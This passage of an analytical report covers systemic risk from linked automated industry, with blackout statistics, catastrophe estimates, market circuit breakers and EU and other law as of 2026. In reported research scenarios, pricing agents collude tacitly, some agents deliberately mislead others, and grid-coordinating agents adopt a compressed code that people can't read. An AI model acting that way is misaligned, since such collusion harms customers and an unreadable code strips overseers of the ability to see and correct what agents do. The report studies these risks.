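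It also leaves out foreign trade, a serious gap for a small country that trades heavily. The steps in the simulation don't correspond to days or weeks, so a government can't learn from the results whether it would have an afternoon or a month to respond. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025), which builds on the index, notes that in 2017 Hungarian firms had to report only transactions with more than about $3,500 in tax. A cheap part that a factory can't run without might therefore be missing from the data.

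### Simulated companies and drawn scenarios

An *agent-based model* gives each company or household its own rules, such as how much stock to keep and what to do when a delivery is late, and lets them interact. The beer game experiments were small examples. These models can include panic buying, bankruptcies and learning, which the equations above leave out. *A framework for modeling interdependencies among households, businesses, and infrastructure systems* (2020) used one to trace disruptions down to a single home or firm. The model's infrastructure layouts did not fully match real ones, and its businesses followed fixed recipes that can't easily describe more complicated production.

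The flexibility of these models is also their weakness, because a researcher may be able to find some combinations of reasonable settings that produce a collapse and others that don't. A model with 20 uncertain settings, each with three reasonable values, has about 3.5 billion combinations, and a researcher can run only a small fraction of them.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses diagrams and written scenarios instead of calculations. One kind of diagram shows which people, ordinary programs and AI agents exchange information or tasks. The other shows the order of events and which later events feed back into earlier ones.

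The main case is an electricity system in which AI agents work at every level, from home batteries to trade between countries. It begins with minor good news, such as a forecast of strong winds. Trading agents that read the news buy electricity contracts, which raises the price. Other agents buy because the price is rising, and trade press reports of the rise attract more buyers. In a variation, competing companies' pricing agents learn that rivals will match an increase, and prices stay high without any agreement. In another, agents that follow trends, bet against them or deliberately mislead others produce a series of bubbles and crashes.

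In the most serious variation, the agents that coordinate the grid develop a compressed code for messages to each other. The code works well, but people can't read it. When an attacker learns to imitate it or a fault disrupts it, the agents' cooperation breaks down, causing blackouts. From their scenarios and earlier research, Darius and colleagues derive 17 risks in seven categories, including early mistakes that later decisions reinforce and agents that leave a system they no longer trust.

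Some evidence supports the early steps. Darius and colleagues cite research that found herding in energy markets during crises, and a simulation in which pricing agents for car chargers colluded to a moderate degree. The later steps are speculative and rest partly on the doubtful claim that links between power and communications networks were decisive in Italy's 2003 blackout.

They acknowledge that their notation has "syntax but not semantics", meaning it has rules for drawing a system but not for calculating what the system will do. The scenarios can help an engineer think of things to test, but they can't show that one danger is more likely than another.

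### Blackouts and heavy tails

Another approach is to study how often failures of different sizes have happened. Blackouts are a good place to start because American utilities have had to report large ones for decades. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analyses 22 years of these reports, from 1984 to 2006. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists similar findings from New Zealand, China and Norway.

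Above a certain size, the probability that a blackout is larger than *x* falls roughly as

P(size > *x*) ∝ *x*^(−*α*)

with *α* close to 1. A blackout ten times as large is then about ten times as rare. Human height behaves very differently, since nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else in the room. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are this common.

Large blackouts can carry more total risk than all medium ones together, where risk means probability times cost. For the grid that covers western North America, Carreras and colleagues estimated that blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carried more than ten times the total risk of those between 100 and 1,000 megawatts. This estimate assumes that costs grow faster than blackout size, because large blackouts last longer. If costs grow only in proportion to size, the ratio is just under three.

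Averages are also unreliable. The true average blackout in the western grid was about 1,500 megawatts, but an average taken over ten years would fall within 500 megawatts of that only about half the time. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, found the same problem in the local networks of five American utilities. For four of them, estimating the average cost of a large event with reasonable accuracy would take at least 100 times as many events as the utilities had recorded in 6 to 17 years. Ahmad and Dobson recommend averaging the logarithms of the costs instead. This gives a stable measure of whether a network is improving, but it deliberately reduces the influence of the worst events.

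The risk of a total blackout is even harder to estimate. The largest western blackout in the record was 30,390 megawatts, and losing the whole grid would mean about 150,000. When Carreras and colleagues added one imaginary blackout of that size to the data, the estimated risk from large blackouts rose almost fivefold. They also report that a blackout above 10,000 megawatts happens about once in 11 years. If the same trend held up to the largest possible size, the whole grid would fail about once in 120 to 200 years, depending on the exact value of *α*. But frequency may fall more steeply at the largest sizes, which could make a total blackout far rarer. No such blackout has happened, so the data can't show which is right.

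Some researchers doubt how much the pattern means. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found that it fitted at most 17 per cent of the events, though these were the largest. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) argues that blackout sizes follow the pattern because city sizes do, and that the average blackout size is finite. If so, the tail reflects where people live more than how failures spread, and there is little reason to expect the same pattern in factories or freight.

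No global catastrophe of this kind is on record. If an event has a constant yearly rate *λ*, the chance that it doesn't happen in *n* years is e^(−*λn*), which falls below 5 per cent only when *λ* is more than about 3/*n*. A century without a catastrophe therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3 per century. Closely linked automated industry is perhaps ten years old, so its history rules out only rates above about 3 per decade.

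### Checking a model against a changing system

Researchers could learn more by testing their models on smaller failures, as Blouin and colleagues did with Venezuela's blackouts. But they rarely get the data, because companies treat their stocks, suppliers and software settings as trade secrets. Diem and colleagues could not see the names of the firms they studied, so they could not ask any of the 32 whether it would really stop without a certain supplier. Payment records also leave out some links, such as free software that two factories both use.

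A model can also become outdated within a year. Of the 32 highest-risk Hungarian firms in 2016, 12 had left the group by 2017 and 12 others had joined it. Software changes faster. If 1,000 linked companies each update one important program a month, something in the network changes about 33 times a day. Darius and colleagues add that a machine learning model that continues training may give different answers to the same data. An engineer who tested a purchasing agent in March can't assume the results still apply in June.

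A model's success in predicting ordinary failures is also weak evidence that it can predict extreme ones. The inoperability model may work well for a 10 per cent loss but give impossible results for a 90 per cent loss. In the network models of sudden collapse, a system can look healthy when it is just above the threshold for collapse.

### Estimates of the probability

A few people have estimated related risks, mostly by judgement. Critch puts the chance of human extinction after societies gradually give up control of their technology at 10 per cent or more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median was about 2 per cent among people with a record of accurate forecasts and 12 per cent among AI experts. These figures include misuse and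 hostile AI, so the risk from linked industry alone could be much smaller.

The methods above don't supply the missing number. The inoperability model and the Hungarian index both begin by assuming that something has failed, so they estimate the size of a loss and not its probability. Fault trees do give probabilities, but someone has to provide a rate for every step. The table tries this for a halt in freight, with invented low and high guesses:

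| Step | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| A serious fault occurs in widely shared control software | once in 2 years | once in 2 years |
| It stops most freight on several continents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| The stoppage lasts ten weeks | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Relief fails so badly that a tenth of humanity dies | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| **Chance per year** | **1 in 2 billion** | **1 in 4,000** |

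The results differ by a factor of 500,000, although each guess might seem reasonable to someone. The steps also affect each other, since a wider stoppage will probably last longer and be harder to relieve. Multiplying separate estimates for each step will therefore tend to give an answer that is too low.

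## Engineering measures and law that limit the danger

The estimated chance of a catastrophe is between 1 in 2 billion and 1 in 4,000 a year, a range too wide to determine how much a government should spend on prevention. But many of the measures also prevent ordinary stoppages, which are frequent and expensive, so companies and governments can justify some of these measures without knowing the chance of a catastrophe.

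Most safety rules apply to a machine, a product or the company that operates it. An inspector can correctly approve the mine's trucks, the steelworks' furnaces and the gear factory's robots, but no inspector checks the stockpile of ore in front of the mill. It shrank from two days' supply to eight hours' supply, and no rule prohibited this or required anyone to assess how it would affect the warehouse's customers.

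### What the engineering measures cost

The simplest protection is to hold more stock. If the steelworks went back from 20 hours of ore to 60, it would tie up $4 million, which at 8 per cent interest costs $320,000 a year, plus handling. If a long repair at the mill would otherwise cost the steelworks $5 million in lost production, the extra ore pays for itself when such repairs happen more than once in about 16 years. If each stoppage also costs its customers $15 million, the ore is worth holding even if repairs happen only once in 60 years. A steelworks that counts only its own losses will hold too little ore, for the same reason that firms underinvest in reliable supply relationships.

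Grid engineers can also design a network to split during a serious disturbance. Automatic switches cut chosen lines, leaving each *island* to balance its own supply and demand, by disconnecting some customers if necessary. Large grids save money by sharing spare generation, and separate grids lose that saving. If ten regions each need 300 megawatts of reserve to cover random variations, they need 3,000 megawatts in total when separate, but only about 950 (300 × √10) when joined, if their variations are independent. A grid that splits only in an emergency can keep most of the saving, but its islands may then be too weak to keep running, as Italy's grid was in 2003.

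Limits on order size are much cheaper. In the simplified run of the beer game, the factory started 68 cases in its busiest week. If no company could order more than 16 cases a week, the factory would never start more than 16 and would never stand idle. Spending limits also helped the AI agents that played the game. However, order limits slow the response to real changes in demand. If customers really wanted 20 cases a week, some would go without until somebody raised the limit. A manager could approve larger orders individually, provided there were few enough to read.

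Limits on how fast automated systems can act need more care. If purchasing software can change its orders only once a day, people have time to notice a mistake, but the delay can make order sizes swing more widely unless the software also makes smaller corrections.

Using different suppliers protects against shared faults but requires more upkeep. Adding a second AI model gives only modest protection. A simple fixed rule may be a better check because it fails in different ways than an AI model does. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can block any order ten times the usual size, regardless of the purchasing agent's reasons.

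Staged updates limit how many customers a bad update can reach. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1 per cent of the affected computers and then waited two hours, longer than it took to withdraw the file, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging also delays updates, which matters most for security patches.

Practising manual operation reduces output only slightly. Suppose the mill's staff run it by hand for one eight-hour shift a month and process 10 per cent less ore during that shift. The mill loses 800 tonnes a month, or about 0.1 per cent of its output. Employing enough people to do this costs more than the lost production, and in a year without emergencies managers can easily mistake them for surplus staff.

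### Automatic halts on stock markets

Financial markets have the longest public record of using an automatic limit on fast, linked decisions. A *circuit breaker* stops trading after a large price move so that people have time to find out what is happening. American markets adopted one in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Many individual shares collapsed during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, but the circuit breaker did not stop trading because the market as a whole had not fallen far enough to trigger it.

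In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, and other regulators added five-minute halts in trading of a single share after a trade at an extreme price, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. A mistaken trade could set off a halt. In April 2013 a new system began blocking such trades instead, by setting a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

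The new system had a severe test on Monday, 24 August 2015, when prices fell steeply as the market opened. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Four-fifths of all exchange-traded products had no halts that day.

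The halts made trading harder partly because traders work out some prices from others. To value a fund, for example, they need prices for the shares it holds. Five minutes after the opening, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies it lists, according to an SEC staff study reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* describes a fund that had ten halts and traded below $50, although one analyst estimated that its shares were never worth less than $71.

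The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the same index. Trading in one was halted twice, and between the halts the gap between its buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times its usual size. The gap at the other two was about six times its usual size. Options on halted funds also went longer without firm prices, even outside the halts.

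None of this proves that the halts caused the trouble, because a halt begins only when a price is already moving wildly. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the halts to a surge in trading just as fewer traders were offering to buy and sell. The halts probably began as a symptom and then made the trouble worse by removing prices that other traders needed.

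The market-wide breaker failed for a simpler reason. Like the controller on the ore bin, it relied on an old reading. The largest S&P 500 fund fell by 7.8 per cent, more than the 7 per cent needed for a halt. But the official index, which controls the breaker, fell by only 5.2 per cent because it still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet started trading.

Exchanges later amended their rules so that a pause in a share's trading lasts until its main exchange has reopened, which stops other exchanges from restarting first (Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2017).

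A circuit breaker can also bring on the fall in prices it is meant to prevent. Investors who expect a halt hurry to sell before it, which pushes the price towards the trigger. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, predicted this with a mathematical model and found that American futures prices did become more volatile as the market neared a halt. China introduced a breaker with a 5 per cent threshold in January 2016. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon scrapped it. Chen told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that regulators should avoid tight thresholds and look for direct signs that a market has stopped working.

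An automatic halt on industrial orders could go wrong in similar ways. If gear factories know that a steelworks stops taking orders when its queue reaches a certain length, they will rush to order before the queue gets that long. Also, a stock market can close for 15 minutes with little harm, but a waterworks can't safely stop disinfecting its water while managers find out what went wrong. Capping or slowing orders for vital goods is usually safer than stopping them.

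### The law in December 2026

The European Union has more of the relevant rules than any other jurisdiction, but many of them have only just started to apply or do not apply yet.

| EU law | Who has duties | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | makers of machines and their safety parts | replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | makers and users of AI in sensitive roles | 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
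| Cyber Resilience Act | makers of software and connected devices | reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2 Directive | larger operators in energy, water, transport, cloud computing, chemicals and some manufacturing | national laws due in October 2024, many of them late |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | operators that a government names as critical | governments had to name them by 17 July 2026 |
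| Product Liability Directive | makers of defective products, including software | products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The Machinery Regulation can treat several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. It can therefore cover the links inside a gear factory, but it can hardly cover links between that factory and another company's steelworks.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. Makers of such AI will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

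The same regulation changed what counts as a safety component. Under its introduction, systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not have a "safety function". Most of the software in the invented industrial chain fits that description, including the dispatch, forecasting and purchasing programs. But the new definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health, whatever its purpose, so lawyers can argue either way about whether a program that orders water chemicals is a safety component. A model on sale before the rules start can stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly.

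AI in machinery will come under the Machinery Regulation instead, and the European Commission must add matching safety requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, this amendment came at short notice and was long contentious.

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security flaws and attacks, so it does little about software that works as designed and orders the wrong amount. NIS2 requires operators to plan for disruption and to consider the security of their direct suppliers, but not their suppliers' suppliers. The Critical Entities directive comes closest to regulating the connections, because it requires companies that a government has named as critical to assess how far they and other sectors depend on each other. It covers eleven sectors, including energy, transport, food and drinking water, but not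 chemical manufacturing.

In 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and official bodies in six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies warn that AI in control systems can tighten coupling and so raise the risk of cascading failure, and they advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They say operators should be able to switch AI features off and return to ordinary automation or manual control, and staff should keep practising the skills this requires. They also suggest sending data out of the plant to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into the plant, and asking suppliers to disclose signs that their AI may act wrongly. This advice is sensible but not binding. It deals mainly with how each operator should manage its own AI and suppliers, and much less with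 what neighbouring operators should tell each other.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes reliability standards for America's interconnected power grid, and these have been mandatory since 2007. Planners must simulate the loss of important lines and generators and show that the rest of the grid can cope. They must also share data so that neighbours can build a common model, and grid operators need plans for restarting after a total blackout. The standards do not cover gas wells and pipelines, whose failures left power plants in Texas short of fuel in 2021.

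The United Kingdom regulates some shared suppliers directly. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* names the first four, which are units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that supply cloud computing and other technology. Oversight began on 13 July 2026. In November the Treasury named five more, including Bloomberg and BlackRock (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that regulators can require these suppliers to test how they would cope with a serious failure, and to report incidents to the authorities and the firms affected. But the regime covers only services to finance, so if one data centre serves a bank and a water company, these powers protect only the bank.

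China's government is mainly promoting faster adoption. In January 2026 its industry ministry and other departments issued a plan for "AI + manufacturing", which 武 and 洪 describe as a way to speed up the use of AI in factories and upgrade industry. They mention no safety duties. The plan is a policy document, not a law with penalties, so factories' binding duties come from other sources such as the Work Safety Law, which requires companies to look for hazards and report accidents. Like most European rules, that law focuses on individual companies.

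### An accident with no rule broken

An invented accident shows how these laws apply together. A water company in an EU city uses an AI agent to buy hypochlorite, the chlorine compound that disinfects its water. Since installing the agent, the company has cut its stock from 30 days' supply to five. It buys from two chemical plants in case one fails, but doesn't know that both take orders through the same cloud service.

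One Friday night in December 2026, the cloud service fails for 14 hours. The agent gets no reply from the first plant, tries the second, and repeats both orders every hour. When the service returns, each plant receives 14 identical orders, and its fraud filter freezes the water company's account. On Monday, clerks at both plants write to the company's purchasing address, where the agent files their messages as routine. The agent treats the hypochlorite as on its way and orders no more. On Wednesday night the tanks run dry. The company tells residents to boil their water, but several hundred people don't get the warning in time and fall ill.

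The law does not seem to have clearly required anyone to foresee this. NIS2 required the water company to consider its direct suppliers. It had two, which looks prudent, but the cloud company was a supplier to those suppliers. If the government named the water company as critical in July, the company's first risk assessment isn't due until spring 2027, nine months after it was notified. The chemical plants have to follow strict rules about chlorine leaks, but those rules don't cover missed deliveries. The agent's maker has no high-risk duties under the AI Act until December 2027, and could still argue then that buying chemicals is not a safety function.

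Reporting works better, but each report covers only part of what happened. Under NIS2, the cloud company has to warn an authority in the country of its main European base within 24 hours. The water company probably has to send its own warning once it knows that the supply is in danger. The chemical plants see only that one customer account among hundreds is frozen, and they have no reason to report it. One authority therefore learns of a cloud failure on Saturday and another learns of a water emergency five days later, but nobody has to connect the two.

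Residents who fall ill can sue the water company under national law. Whether they can sue the agent's maker may depend on when it put the agent on the market. If that was before 9 December 2026, the 1985 directive applies, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. Under the new directive, software clearly counts as a product, and claimants don't have to prove that its maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. They also have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to the software, which could matter a great deal for linked systems. If two companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from either.

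The new directive covers only injuries to people, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A restaurant that closes for a week because it has no safe water can't claim under it. The owner would have to show under national law that somebody was careless or broke a contract, and every company could reply that it followed the rules. The cloud company's contracts probably limit compensation to a credit on the two plants' bills. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made fault in AI cases easier to prove. Local businesses that had no part in the decisions would therefore probably bear much of the cost.

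### Rules for the connections themselves

A register of dependencies could have exposed the problem in advance. If the water company had listed its two chemical suppliers, and each supplier had listed its cloud service, a simple program could have combined the lists and found in seconds that both suppliers relied on the same service. Banks and insurers in the EU have had to keep similar registers of their technology suppliers since 2025.

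The main objection to a register is the need for secrecy. A list of what each waterworks needs to keep running would be very useful to an attacker, and CISA warns that collecting plant data in one place can help attackers target particular equipment. Companies also don't want competitors to see who their suppliers are. A regulator could reduce both problems by limiting the register to vital supplies and telling each company only about overlaps that affect it. Registers also go out of date, as the list of Hungary's riskiest firms did within a year. A register updated yearly would miss some changes, but it would still identify two plants that have used the same cloud service for years.

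A stress test can find problems that a list would miss. A regulator might ask every water company, chemical plant and haulier in a country how it would manage three days without a certain cloud service. The answers are most useful when compared, because ten companies may all plan to hire the same tanker firm. If 500 companies each spent 20 working days on the test at $800 a day, it would cost $8 million. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost Britain an estimated £1.9 billion, so a test would be worthwhile if it prevented even a small part of one such stoppage. Written answers can be too optimistic, though. Switching the service off would reveal more, but it could cause the stoppage that the test is meant to prevent.

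Incident reports would be more useful if companies had to name the outside systems involved and include near misses, such as a week when a plant almost ran out of hypochlorite. Managers may fear that such a report will help someone sue them. American aviation addressed a similar fear in 1976, when NASA, which does not regulate airlines, began collecting confidential reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A scheme for industry would also need enough staff to read the reports, because the few that matter could be lost among thousands about late deliveries.

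Limits on coupling, such as mandatory stockpiles, are the most direct remedy, though their costs vary widely. EU countries already have to hold emergency oil stocks worth about 90 days of net imports. A similar rule for water chemicals would be cheap. A city of a million people using 200 litres each a day, treated with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, needs 400 kilograms of chlorine a day. Increasing its stock from five days' supply to 30 would take ten more tonnes, costing perhaps $20,000. Storage is harder because hypochlorite loses strength within weeks and chlorine gas is poisonous. Sites with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine also come under EU rules on major accidents. A water company that stored more gas would reduce the danger of running out but increase the danger of a leak.

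A rule requiring minimum stocks of all goods would cost far more than one limited to essentials. American manufacturers ship roughly $7 trillion of goods a year, so ten extra days of stock would tie up about $190 billion and cost some $15 billion a year in interest at 8 per cent. A country that adopted such a rule alone would also put its factories at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Companies face the same bargaining problem when they compete to drop human checks. Minimum stocks therefore make most sense for the few goods that people can't live without, and for the parts and chemicals needed to make them.

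Most of these measures address breakdowns and runaway interactions. They would do much less about industries that no longer need people, where the aim would be for people to keep some power to refuse them land, permits or essential parts. A yearly exercise would help with all three dangers. The operator of any vital plant should have to show that people can stop it and supply its customers another way until it restarts. The exercise would be expensive for a plant with no stocks or trained staff, which would give its owner a financial reason to keep both.
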